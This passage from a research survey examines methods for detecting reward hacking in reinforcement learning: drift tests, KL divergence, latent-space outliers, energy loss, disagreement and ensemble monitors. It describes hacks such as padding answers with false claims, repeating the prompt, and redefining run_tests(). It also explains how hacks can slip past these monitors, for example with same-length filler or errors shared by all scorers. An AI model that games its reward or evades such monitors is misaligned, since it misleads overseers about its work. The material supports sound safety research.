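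The method depends on the rubric-guided answers staying good. Mahmoud and colleagues used the panel to check this in both weak-verifier runs. In medicine, these answers scored between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout, at least 0.45 higher than any score the policy achieved without the rubric. Longer answers didn't explain how the gap changed, since in each field answer length grew more in the weak-verifier run, where the gap stopped closing, than in the strong-verifier run, where it kept closing.

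These checks matter because a policy that learned to ignore its instructions would also have a gap of zero, since it would write the same answers with and without the rubric. Training might produce such a policy if developers added the gap to the reward. The method also requires a policy that can already do well when told what to include. For a hard programming problem, a list of requirements may not help the policy write a working solution, and then there is no good answer to compare with. The evidence so far is limited to four main runs and two larger ones, each with a single random seed and all on models from one family.

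The gap also can't detect faults in the rubric. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the three models on the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of questions when they saw the rubric. Without it, they preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4%. They then rated the trained policy's answers about one point higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.9 lower for conciseness. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. The policy had learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. The gap kept closing throughout that run, which an engineer would have taken as a reason to continue training.

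## Does a change in the distribution of outputs reveal reward hacking?

In that last medical run, the gap kept closing while the policy's answers grew longer and included more false claims. Comparing the new answers with the old ones would have revealed the extra length. Engineers monitor deployed models with such comparisons, which need neither labels nor the model's confidence. During training, however, a policy's answers also change when it is learning what its designers want.

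### How a drift test works

A *two-sample test* checks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of running such tests on images. The engineer first represents each image as a list of numbers, such as its raw pixels, a compressed code from another network, or the probabilities that the monitored classifier gives to each class. The engineer then compares a window of current data with the reference data and concludes that the distributions differ if the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

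The simplest test takes one feature at a time. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative curves,

Z = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_new(z)|,

where F(z) is the share of the data with a value of at most z. Testing K features gives K chances of a false alarm, so the engineer rejects equality only if some feature's p-value is below 0.05/K, a rule called the Bonferroni correction. *Maximum mean discrepancy* compares all the features at once:

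MMD² = (average similarity within the reference set) + (average similarity within the new set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets),

where similarity falls from 1 towards 0 as two points move apart. One can also train a *domain classifier* to tell reference data from new data, then check whether it beats guessing on examples it hasn't seen.

Rabanser and colleagues added noise to images, rotated them or removed some images from one class, then measured how often each method detected the change. Testing each of the classifier's output probabilities separately worked best, detecting 47% of the shifts with 100 new images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. The domain classifier detected 21%, 51% and 67%. When a shift affected only a tenth of the images, even the best method needed 1,000 images to detect it about half the time.

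Hacks that are still rare would be similarly hard to detect. If an engineer compares 256 current rollouts with 256 reference rollouts on 32 features, the corrected test detects a change only when the observed cumulative distribution of some feature shifts by about 17 percentage points. A hack in 10% of rollouts shifts the underlying distributions by at most 10 points, so the test will usually miss it. The calculation also assumes that the rollouts are independent. If all 256 come from 16 prompts, two training steps can differ just because they used different prompts, so it is safer to run every checkpoint on the same fixed set of prompts.

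The representation that worked best on images is poorly suited to detecting reward hacking. If the monitored model is the scorer, its outputs are the rewards, which training is designed to raise, so their distribution would change even without reward hacking.

### Good runs set off the alarm too

If honest learning raises a policy's success rate from 30% to 60%, the difference between samples of 256 rollouts taken before and after is about seven standard errors. A drift test on the pass rate would detect this increase, but it would give the same result if hacks accounted for all of it. Collecting more data doesn't help, because a larger sample only lets the test detect smaller changes, and honest learning also changes the policy's distribution from the first update.

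Drift tests also flag harmless shifts in deployment. Rabanser and colleagues found that the official training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, differ significantly, although the split is supposed to be random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰), which doesn't harm the classifier. In another experiment, the reference photographs showed objects from one side and the new ones showed them from the other. The tests detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy had not fallen.

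They used labels to distinguish harmful drift from harmless drift. The domain classifier picked out the new examples it most confidently classified as new, a person labelled those, and the shift counted as harmful if the monitored model often got them wrong. This required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the examples. In a training run, reviewers could read the 20 rollouts that look least like the reference set. They would probably see a hack if it was both common and unusual-looking, but the share of hacks among those 20 would be a poor estimate of the share in the whole run.

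### Fixed and rolling references

Most drift methods leave the choice of reference distribution to the engineer. A fixed reference, such as rollouts from before reinforcement learning, soon produces a permanent alarm because the policy moves away from its starting point in the first steps and normally never returns. After that, the test gives no new information.

A rolling reference, such as the rollouts from ten steps earlier, can miss a hack that grows slowly. Suppose a hack grows steadily from nothing to 40% of rollouts over 200 steps, and the engineer monitors a feature that identifies it perfectly. At step 100 the hack's share is 20%, up from 18% ten steps before. With 256 rollouts per step, the standard error of that difference is about 3.5 points, so the test gives an alarm about 9% of the time, compared with 5% if nothing had changed. Against the fixed reference, the same hack would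 be obvious by about step 20, when it reaches 4% of rollouts.

A longer lag makes the rolling test more sensitive to slow hacking, but also to slow learning. A reasonable compromise is to move the reference forward only after reviewers have audited a sample of rollouts from the new checkpoint, so that an alarm means the policy has changed since the last audit.

### Why KL divergence measures distance and not harm

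The KL divergence from the starting model also compares the policy with a fixed reference. Engineers can read both models' probabilities directly, so they don't need a statistical test to establish that the policy has changed. But the divergence depends only on those probabilities, so it rises when the policy learns the intended task as well as when it learns to hack the reward.

The KL divergence of the trained policy from the starting model can be larger for a harmless change than for a harmful one. Suppose the starting model opens 1% of its answers with a harmless phrase and the trained policy opens all of them that way. That change alone adds log 100, or 4.6 nats. If the starting model already used a hack in 30% of rollouts and the trained policy uses it in 90%, that adds only 0.8 nats. An alarm set at 2 nats would go off for the phrase and miss the hack.

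### Adding distance to a confidence estimate

Distance can still improve other estimators. The confidence method ATC tends to overestimate accuracy when new inputs are unlike the old ones, because classifiers can be very confident about inputs they have never learned to handle. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) adds a distance check to ATC. The check takes the classifier's internal representation of each input just before the final layer and computes its average distance to the 25 nearest training examples. The distance threshold is set so that 99% of the reference inputs pass. ATC then counts a prediction as correct only if it is confident enough and the input is close enough.

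This reduced ATC's average error by a median of 30% across their image tasks when each class had its own distance threshold. The error fell from 18.0 to 14.5 points on unfamiliar kinds of animal, and from 49.5 to 16.0 for classifiers trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographed house numbers. It rose from 7.2 to 9.1 on pictures from wildlife cameras, which the researchers attribute to classes missing from the reference set.

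The overconfident judge described earlier gave 1,000 verdicts, 950 of them confident, and 300 of the confident verdicts passed hacks. If only those hacks lie beyond the distance threshold, the check lowers the estimated accuracy from 95% to the correct 65%. If 200 honest solutions also lie beyond it because they use a new method, the estimate drops too far, to 45%. If the hacks resemble honest work, the estimate stays at 95%.

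Roschewitz and Glocker acknowledge that counting every distant input as an error can be too pessimistic, but they argue that an unnecessary audit is better than false confidence. That is reasonable for a medical classifier that isn't supposed to change. A policy in training, however, is meant to learn new behavior, and the rule counts all new behavior as errors.

### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

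In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made the first direct attempt to detect reward hacking by measuring the distance between output distributions. They trained policies of many sizes on flawed rewards and found that hacking could appear suddenly as the policies grew. In one simulation, a policy controls cars joining a motorway, and the designers want short commutes but reward high average speed. Small policies merge with the traffic. Larger ones stop their cars on the ramp, which keeps the average speed high because traffic on the motorway doesn't have to slow down, but the stopped cars never arrive. Four of the nine flawed rewards produced a sudden change like this, which extrapolating from smaller policies would not have predicted.

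Their benchmark, Polynomaly, gives a detector one *trusted policy*, a small or medium-sized one that people have verified to behave acceptably, and asks for a verdict on other policies. The baseline detectors run the policy under test. At regular intervals, they compare its probabilities for the next action, P, with the probabilities Q that the trusted policy would assign in the same situation. One measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

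JSD = ½KL(P‖M) + ½KL(Q‖M), with M = ½(P + Q),

and the other is the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. The detector's score is the mean of these distances over the rollout, or their range.

The table gives each detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random problematic policy above a random acceptable one. Guessing gives 50%.

| Task and flaw in the reward | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
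|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, goals wrongly weighted | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed counted only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed instead of commute time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, goals wrongly weighted | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic policy, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

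Every detector falls below 60% on at least one task, and choosing the right one for each task would have required labels. The range may do better in the epidemic simulation because the harmful policy differs sharply from the trusted one only at certain moments, and an average would hide those differences.

The samples are also tiny. The first task has 21 pairs of problematic and acceptable policies, so a single pair changes the AUROC by almost five points. Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F-1 score over all thresholds. On the first task, this is 0.824 for all three detectors, the same score as flagging every policy. One of the researchers labelled the policies by their true reward and left out the ambiguous ones, which probably made the task easier. Still, the tasks do test harmless novelty, because the detectors had to distinguish bad policies from acceptable ones that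 also differed from the trusted policy. On two of the five tasks, the average distances hardly separated the two groups.

### What followed

Small differences between actions can add up. *Correlated Proxies* gives an example from a simulation of diabetes treatment, in which a policy chooses an insulin dose every five minutes. Two policies choose similar doses at each step but produce very different glucose levels. The paper therefore compares *occupancy measures*, which record how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. Penalising differences in occupancy measures prevented hacking more reliably than penalising differences between actions. The two comparisons are equivalent for a model that writes a single answer, but they can differ for an agent that edits files or runs commands, where a small change in what it types can have large effects.

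Even the better distance may not separate hacking from improvement. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compares three policies in simple grid games: a safe policy F, a hacking policy H trained on the observed reward, and an "oracle" policy O trained on the true reward. Write J for a policy's observed reward and D for its distance from F. A penalty with weight λ ranks the oracle policy first only if

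J_O − λD_O > J_F and J_O − λD_O > J_H − λD_H.

When the hack scores higher than the oracle policy and lies farther away, λ must therefore be below (J_O − J_F)/D_O and above (J_H − J_O)/(D_H − D_O). Suppose the safe policy scores 10, the oracle policy scores 14 at a distance of 2, and the hack scores 20. If the hack's distance is 8, any λ between 1 and 2 works. If its distance is 3, λ would have to be below 2 and above 6, which is impossible. If the hack is no farther away than the oracle policy, no λ works. The researchers ran ten random seeds for each of four games and found that in many cases no suitable λ existed.

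### Outliers in a reward model's latent space

More recent work on language models changes the representation instead. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, build a reward model called InfoRM that is meant to keep only the features of a response that matter to human preferences. It converts each response X into a vector S of 128 or 256 numbers and predicts from S which of two responses people prefer, Y. Its training objective is

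maximise I(S; Y) − β·I(X; S | Y),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The first term rewards S for predicting preferences, and the second charges it for carrying anything else about the response. In practice, the model adds noise to S and pays a penalty when S departs from a standard normal distribution, so it has a reason to drop details that don't help the prediction. This is an *information bottleneck*.

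The detector compares the policy's responses with those of the supervised model from which reinforcement learning started:

1. Compute S for many of the supervised model's responses, and record their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ.
2. For each response from the current policy, compute the squared *Mahalanobis distance*, D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ). This measures deviation relative to normal variation, so a given difference counts for more in a direction where ordinary responses hardly vary.
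3. If the reference vectors are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as S has dimensions. Use this to compute the probability of a distance at least as large.
4. Flag the response if that probability is below 1%. The share of flagged responses is the *Mahalanobis outlier probability*, or MOP.

With 128 dimensions, D² averages 128 for ordinary responses, and the threshold of about 168 should give a false-alarm rate of 1%. The actual rate may differ because the researchers trim the most distant reference responses and apply a further mapping that makes hacked responses stand out.

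They tested this on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 15 data sets. When they trained policies against a standard reward model and used InfoRM only as a monitor, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Late in these runs, GPT-4 also became less likely to prefer the policy's answers to the supervised model's. In a test with one model and two data sets, stopping a run when MOP rose gave better answers than training with a KL penalty.

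The evidence that the outliers are hacks depends on labels from GPT-4, which was told to count a response as hacked if it was severely repetitive, refused an ordinary request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. This definition didn't involve the reward, so a response that went off topic for unrelated reasons would count as a hack, and a fluent false claim that the reward model overrated would count as normal. The result therefore shows that InfoRM's outliers match these three conspicuous faults.

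Miao and colleagues tested one kind of benign change. The responses that GPT-4 labeled normal came from the same trained policies and stayed close to the supervised model's responses. But these policies were learning to be more helpful or harmless in conversation, where good answers probably look much the same before and after training. A policy that learns to solve problems it used to fail would be a harder test.

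The researchers also subtracted the Mahalanobis distance from the reward as a penalty during training, and MOP then stayed low. That is weak evidence that hacking had stopped, because training was directly reducing the quantity that MOP measures. GPT-4's comparisons are better evidence. On one set of potentially harmful requests, GPT-4 preferred the Llama2-7B policy trained with InfoRM and the penalty 65.8% of the time, and the one trained with a standard reward model 6.4% of the time.

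### Energy loss in the final layer

A related team looked for a sign of hacking inside the policy. Each layer of a language model receives a list of numbers, its hidden state, and passes on another. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, define a layer's *energy loss* as

ΔE = ‖h_in‖₁ − ‖h_out‖₁,

where ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the hidden state. They average it over all the tokens in a response. Unlike monitors that learn patterns in the policy's hidden states or gradients, this requires only two sums per token.

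In four models, energy loss in the final layer rose throughout reinforcement learning, mainly because the layer's output shrank. Responses labelled as hacked had larger losses than normal responses from the same policy. Earlier layers gave less consistent results. The researchers describe hacking as an "excessive" increase but give no general threshold. Because energy loss also rises in ordinary training, an engineer would need earlier runs with known outcomes to set one.

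They also offer a theoretical explanation, in which a high energy loss limits how much a response can depend on its prompt. The limit on the mutual information between prompt X and response Y is

I(X; Y) ≤ E[(ΔE + α)²]/(2σ²) + log √(2πσ²),

where σ is a constant and α is the average of ‖h_out‖₁ minus the average of ‖h_in‖₁. But α is then simply the negative of the average energy loss, so E[(ΔE + α)²] is the variance of the energy loss. If training raised the energy loss of every response by the same amount, the bound wouldn't change. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why a higher average should go with hacking, and the case rests on the experiments.

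Those experiments used the same GPT-4 prompt to label hacked dialogue responses. GPT-4 couldn't reliably identify hacks in summaries, so the researchers used InfoRM's outliers as the labels there. The summary result therefore shows that two distributional signals agree, and both could be reacting to the same harmless change. Two human annotators checked 200 cases from each task and agreed with GPT-4 on 97.5% of the dialogue responses and with InfoRM on 95% of the summaries. These figures would mean little if hacks were rare in the samples. If only 5% of the summaries were hacks, a labeller that never flagged anything would also agree with the annotators 95% of the time.

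Penalising changes in energy loss improved the policies. With Llama3-8B, human judges preferred the resulting policy's answers in 49% of comparisons and those of a policy trained with a KL penalty in 19%. Energy loss is therefore a promising regulariser, but a penalty can improve training without identifying which responses are hacks.

### Choosing what to compare

Drift in the monitored features is specific to hacking when honest learning does not change those features. In InfoRM, this specificity seems to come mostly from the information bottleneck. Outliers in the latent space of a standard reward model, which lacks the bottleneck, did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. The distance measure also mattered, since hacked and normal responses overlapped heavily in InfoRM's latent space under Euclidean distance.

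Engineers can also compare only accepted rollouts, one problem at a time, which removes much of the change that success itself causes. Honest improvement makes accepted programs more common, but the new ones should often resemble those the scorer accepted before for the same problem. If the pass rate instead rises from 30% to 60% entirely through hacks, half of the accepted programs will be of a new kind. This comparison doesn't work for problems the policy had never solved, because they have no earlier passes, and a new honest method would still set off a false alarm.

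The most specific features come from knowledge of the task. A legitimate solution doesn't need to define its own run_tests(), so any increase in programs that do so is suspicious, even if the policy is becoming more skilled. These features catch only hacks that someone has anticipated.

A test based on monitored features misses any hack that leaves those features unchanged. A monitor of response length, for instance, misses a hack that replaces content with filler of the same length. Rabanser and colleagues note that it is trivial to construct shifts that don't show up in a compressed representation. They expect such shifts to be very rare when nobody is looking for them, and don't offer their methods as a defence against deliberate attacks. Training a policy is a search for reward, and it favours unmonitored hacks over monitored ones only if the monitor affects the reward. Pan and colleagues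 warned that a detector used in training would have to withstand this optimisation pressure.

InfoRM can miss reward hacking even without such pressure. If the people who compared responses never checked citations, their preferences didn't depend on whether a citation was real, so training favors discarding that information at the bottleneck. A response with an invented source can then have the same vector as one with a genuine source, and therefore the same reward and the same distance from the reference. A monitor is more likely to detect the invented source if its features include information the scorer didn't use, such as the result of looking up the citation.

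## Does disagreement between models reveal reward hacking?

A second scorer that looks up citations would rate the answer with the invented source lower than the first scorer does, and an engineer can see that difference without a label. Engineers already use disagreements like this to estimate how often deployed classifiers are wrong.

### Two networks disagree about as often as they err

Two classifiers that are each wrong on 10% of inputs could disagree on between 0% and 20% of them, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found that the disagreement rate is usually close to the error rate. In one experiment, they trained image classifiers on 10,000 small photographs. Networks trained on separate data were wrong on 34.1% of new images and disagreed on 35.4%. Networks trained on the same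 data, with only their random starting values different, were wrong on 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7%.

Disagreement between training runs matches their error when the runs' votes are calibrated as a group. If a pneumonia classifier is trained 100 times with different random seeds, this means, for example, that 80% of the X-rays that 80 of the runs call pneumonia really show pneumonia. Two runs picked at random disagree on such an X-ray with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. A random run is also wrong 32% of the time, because it errs 20% of the time on the X-rays that show pneumonia and 80% of the time on the rest. Both rates are 2q(1 − q) for every share of votes q, so disagreement equals error when averaged over all inputs and training runs. If the group is not perfectly calibrated, the two averages differ by at most its calibration error.

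This calibration isn't guaranteed on new kinds of data. Jiang and colleagues tested networks on photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same objects. With pretrained networks, disagreement roughly matched error for most combinations of training and test data, but not for networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, add that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when an engineer most needs the estimate. They also note that checking the calibration requires labels.

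Reward hacking can break the calibration. Suppose 40% of current rollouts are hacks that every copy of a scorer accepts, and on the other 60% the copies are calibrated and wrong 10% of the time. The copies then disagree on only 6% of all rollouts, although each is wrong on 46%.

### Agreement on a line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to use disagreement that doesn't require calibration. They compared hundreds of networks on more than 20 shifts. For many shifts, a network's accuracy on the new data is almost a linear function of its accuracy on the reference data, once both have gone through Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve:

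Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(reference accuracy) + b.

Finding a and b this way requires labels for the new data. But when accuracy follows such a line, the rate at which pairs of networks agree follows nearly the same line and can be measured without labels. The engineer fits a and b to the agreement rates, then applies them to each network's known reference accuracy. With a = 0.8 and b = −0.2, for example, a network that is right on 80% of the reference data should be right on about 68% of the new data.

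A refined version, ALine-D, also uses each network's own agreement with the others. On the eight shifts where agreement followed a line, its average error was between 0.3 and 3.9 percentage points, compared with 2.6 to 9.0 points when accuracy was read directly from the agreement rate. On the other two shifts, which involved cancer tissue and wildlife cameras, ALine-D was off by about 5 points and the confidence method ATC by about 12. An engineer can tell these cases apart without labels by checking whether the agreement rates fall on a line.

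The method also works with checkpoints from a single training run, which would be convenient in reinforcement learning. Baek and colleagues tried this with ordinary classifiers and got average errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points on two image shifts. But those classifiers were trained on correct labels, and the checkpoints of a hacking policy may increasingly agree on wrong answers that the scorer accepts.

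A shared hack can also pass the method's own check. Suppose several scorers are each right on 80% of reference rollouts and agree with one another on 80%. If 40% of current rollouts are hacks that all of them accept, and the rest resemble the reference set, their agreement rises to 0.6 × 80% + 40% = 88%, while their accuracy drops to 48%. Agreement rates slightly above or below 80% would shift similarly, so they would still lie close to a line, as the check requires. The method would then estimate an accuracy of about 88%, 40 points too high.

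### D3M and harmless drift

A monitor can also use disagreement just to decide when to raise an alarm. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, designed a method called D3M that is meant to detect harmful drift and ignore the harmless kind. It has three stages:

1. *Train.* Fit a classifier whose last layer is Bayesian, so that for each input it produces a probability distribution over the raw outputs instead of a single set of them. The average prediction serves as the deployed model.
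2. *Calibrate.* Draw m held-out reference inputs. Sample K complete sets of predictions from the Bayesian layer and compute the share of inputs on which each set differs from the deployed model. Record the largest of these K shares, the *maximum disagreement rate*. Repeat this many times to obtain its usual range.
3. *Deploy.* Compute the same quantity for m new inputs. Raise an alarm if it reaches the (1 − α) quantile of the recorded values, where α is the acceptable rate of false alarms.

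For instance, if the maximum disagreement rate stays below 18% in nine out of ten calibration rounds, an engineer who accepts a 10% false alarm rate would set the threshold at 18%.

D3M measures whether models that fit the old data disagree on the new data, whereas a drift test checks whether the inputs have changed. If a hospital begins to scan older patients and every plausible version of the classifier still gives the same diagnoses, disagreement stays low and D3M raises no alarm. Rosenfeld and Garg's bound uses a similar idea but trains a critic to disagree. D3M only samples alternative models, so it needs no further training or access to the training data after deployment.

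Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. The table shows how often each method detected the shift from 50 new inputs, with α set at 10%. Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, trains new models after deployment to disagree.

| Method | Heart disease, other hospitals | Newly collected photographs | Tissue slides, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |
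| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Ensemble of networks | 64% | 68% | 82% |
| Domain classifier | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 27% | 5% | 69% |

On the photographs, the two drift tests detected almost nothing, but the three methods based on several sets of predictions did much better. D3M's results varied widely on the heart data, with a standard deviation of 33 points across ten runs. The evidence that D3M ignores harmless drift comes from hospital records, where a model trained on data from before 2018 lost little accuracy in later years and D3M raised few alarms. When the researchers trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added other age groups, accuracy fell and D3M detected the change.

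The theory assumes that the correct labels don't change and that the true labelling rule is one of the alternatives. Under these assumptions, if accuracy falls, the true rule is an alternative that fits the old data and disagrees more with the model on the new data. The paper also says that a rise in disagreement of at least 2(κ + ε) implies a real loss of accuracy, where κ limits the distance between the old and new input distributions and ε is the tolerated error on the old data. But a step in the same proof shows that disagreement can't rise by more than κ, so this condition never holds unless κ and ε are both zero. An alarm therefore means that accuracy has become uncertain, and honest new solutions would also set it off if the alternatives disagreed about them.

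D3M can also miss harmful drift, however many inputs it is given, because it compares the highest disagreement rate any alternative model reaches on old inputs with the highest any reaches on new ones. Suppose one alternative disagrees with the deployed model on 10% of old inputs and 2% of new ones, while another disagrees on 1% of old inputs and 8% of new ones. The second alternative's increase is the warning sign, but the maximum falls from 10% to 8%. Such cases are less likely when the deployed model is more accurate, because fewer alternatives that disagree with it on the old data would fit that data equally well.

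For detecting reward hacking, the method's most serious weakness is that it draws each predicted label at random from the model's probabilities. The researchers added this step because sampling only the last layer gives predictions that are too similar. When a model gives one label a 99% probability, the sampled labels will rarely differ. If the monitored model is a judge that confidently passes a hack, the maximum disagreement rate could therefore fall as the hack spreads.

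### Ensembles of reward models

Most work on disagreement in reinforcement learning uses it to improve the reward. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiments of Gao and colleagues with five reward models instead of one. The five had the same training data and differed only in their random seeds. A larger "gold" reward model again stood in for people, and in some runs the researchers flipped 25% of its labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They combined the five scores in three ways:

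- the mean;
- the minimum, or *worst-case optimisation*;
- the mean minus λ times the variance, or *uncertainty-weighted optimisation*.

For example, suppose an honest response scores 3.5 with all five models, while a hack scores 8 with one and 3 with the other four. The hack's mean is 4, so the first rule ranks it above the honest response. The second rule gives the hack its minimum score, 3. The hack's variance is 4, so the third rule, with λ = 0.5, gives it 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 2. Both of these rules rank the honest response higher, since it scores 3.5 under every rule.

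In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, neither cautious rule led to overoptimisation, but averaging the reward models' scores did when labels were noisy. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules delayed overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as strong to prevent overoptimisation, which noticeably reduced performance.

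In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained the same language model five times with different seeds, at each of three sizes, and then fine-tuned each copy five times. The resulting 25 reward models per task and size had almost the same accuracy on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Disagreement also grew during reinforcement learning, as a monitor based on it would need, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

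Disagreement did not grow for every hack. The researchers identified five changes that appeared whether they trained policies against a single reward model or the whole ensemble. Policies trained to be helpful wrote about half of their answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Policies rewarded for summary quality wrote summaries twice as long and copied longer passages from the source, while those rewarded for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. Every reward model gave higher scores to outputs with these changes, so disagreement between the models did not reveal them.

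### Searching for responses that divide the scorers

Disagreement can also guide a search for hacks before training starts. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) introduced Adv-RM, which trains a separate policy to find responses that one reward model overrates. With R₁ as the reward model under attack and R₂ as a second one, the attacking policy maximises

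R₁ − λR₂,

where λ is between 8 and 12. A response earns this reward only if R₁ scores it above the starting model's average for that prompt. The researchers then keep only those responses for which R₁ − λR₂ is unusually high compared with ordinary responses.

In a test with a gold reward model, an attack counted as successful if R₁ rated the response above average while the gold model rated it about two standard deviations below. On test prompts, Adv-RM succeeded every time, whereas training a policy for too long against R₁ succeeded 1.3% of the time. Adv-RM also worked against three leading reward models. Human judges confirmed 100% of the attacks on a Skywork model, which gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt; 83% on Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron 70B, which rewarded long texts with gibberish in the middle; and 79% on Nvidia's Nemotron 340B, which rewarded responses without punctuation.

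The researchers added about 1,000 of these responses to the training data as examples of bad answers and trained a new reward model. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked, and policies trained against the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps. This took three times the computing time of standard training.

Disagreement was informative as a monitoring signal only when it was very large. Its correlation with the gold score was −0.05 for ordinary responses and −0.70 for the attacking policy's. The second figure comes from responses selected because R₂ scored them low, so it may exaggerate how well disagreement would work in an ordinary run. Reviewing the most disputed rollouts may not save labels either. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a negative result for using disagreement to choose examples, though with only three random seeds,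 and cites Gleave and Irving's 2022 finding that choosing by ensemble uncertainty was no better than choosing at random.

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss a bad response if all the reward models overrate it.

### How much a second scorer can reveal

The earlier best-of-100 example can show how much difference shared errors make. In that example, error made up 1.77 of the winner's average score of 3.55.

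Split that error, which had a variance of 1, into two independent parts, C + E. Every scorer makes the error C, which has a variance of 0.8. Each scorer also has its own error E, with a variance of 0.2. Since the parts contribute to the winner's score in proportion to their variances, the expected score breaks down as

3.55 = 1.77 (true reward) + 1.42 (shared error) + 0.35 (the scorer's own error).

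A second scorer's score for the winning rollout includes the same true reward and shared error, but its own error is zero on average because the rollout was selected using only the first scorer. The second scorer therefore rates the winner at 3.19, only 0.35 lower than the first. The first scorer overrates the winner by 1.77, so the disagreement reveals about a fifth of that error.

The table gives the results for other shares, and also for selecting with the average of five scorers.

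| Share of error variance common to all scorers | Overrating with one scorer | How much lower a second scorer rates the winner | Overrating when five scorers are averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 1.77 | 0.89 | 1.19 |
| 80% | 1.77 | 0.35 | 1.55 |
| 100% | 1.77 | 0 | 1.77 |

An engineer can measure the gap of 0.35 accurately by averaging over a few hundred prompts, but she can't estimate the overrating from it without knowing how much of the overrating the scorers share. If she has labelled rollouts from before training, she can compute how strongly the scorers' errors correlate on those, though the correlation may be higher on the rollouts that training produces.

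Averaging more scorers soon stops helping. When 80% of the error variance is shared, five scorers reduce the overrating from 1.77 to 1.55, and infinitely many would reduce it only to 1.50. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a rate at which averaging reward models from different training runs reduces hacking, but averaging can remove only the errors that vary from run to run.

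When the reward is the average of the five models' scores, their disagreement reveals even less. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, the spread among the five scores is statistically independent of their average, so choosing the rollout with the highest average leaves the expected spread the same as for random rollouts. Disagreement among real reward models is somewhat more informative. In the runs of Coste and colleagues with noisy labels, the variance among the five grew about 2.5 times when the policy was trained on their mean. The likely reason is that reward models differ more on unfamiliar text, which the assumption of normal, independent errors leaves out. A rise in disagreement is therefore worth investigating, but honest new behaviour can also cause one because it is unfamiliar too.

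### Which kinds of diversity reduce shared error

Changing the random seed during fine-tuning takes the least compute of any way to get a second reward model, but it also helps least. Eisenstein and colleagues used their largest reward models to pick the best of many summaries. The chosen summaries beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model and 87.3% with five that differed only in the fine-tuning seed. With five that differed in the pretraining seed, the figure was 90%. Seed-based ensembles may not need separate networks. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three small output layers on one shared network did about as well as three full reward models.

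Pretraining seeds matter because models with the same pretraining share many of their later mistakes. When a response was chosen because one reward model scored it highest, others with the same pretraining also overrated it, while those with different pretraining rated it significantly lower. The gap did not shrink with larger models. But all five hacks persisted even across models with different pretraining, so varying the pretraining is far from enough.

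Training models on different data probably helps more than changing only the seed, but the evidence is indirect. In image experiments by Jiang and colleagues, groups of networks trained on separate data had about half the calibration error of groups trained on the same data. Eisenstein and colleagues judged their trained policies with two models, one trained on the same preference data as the reward models and another, PaLM 2, that was not. The policies declined more at high KL divergence when PaLM 2 judged them, but PaLM 2 also came from a different model family, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the data from that of the family. New data from the same raters may not help with every hack. For example, lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the preference for lists didn't come from an obvious bias in the labels.

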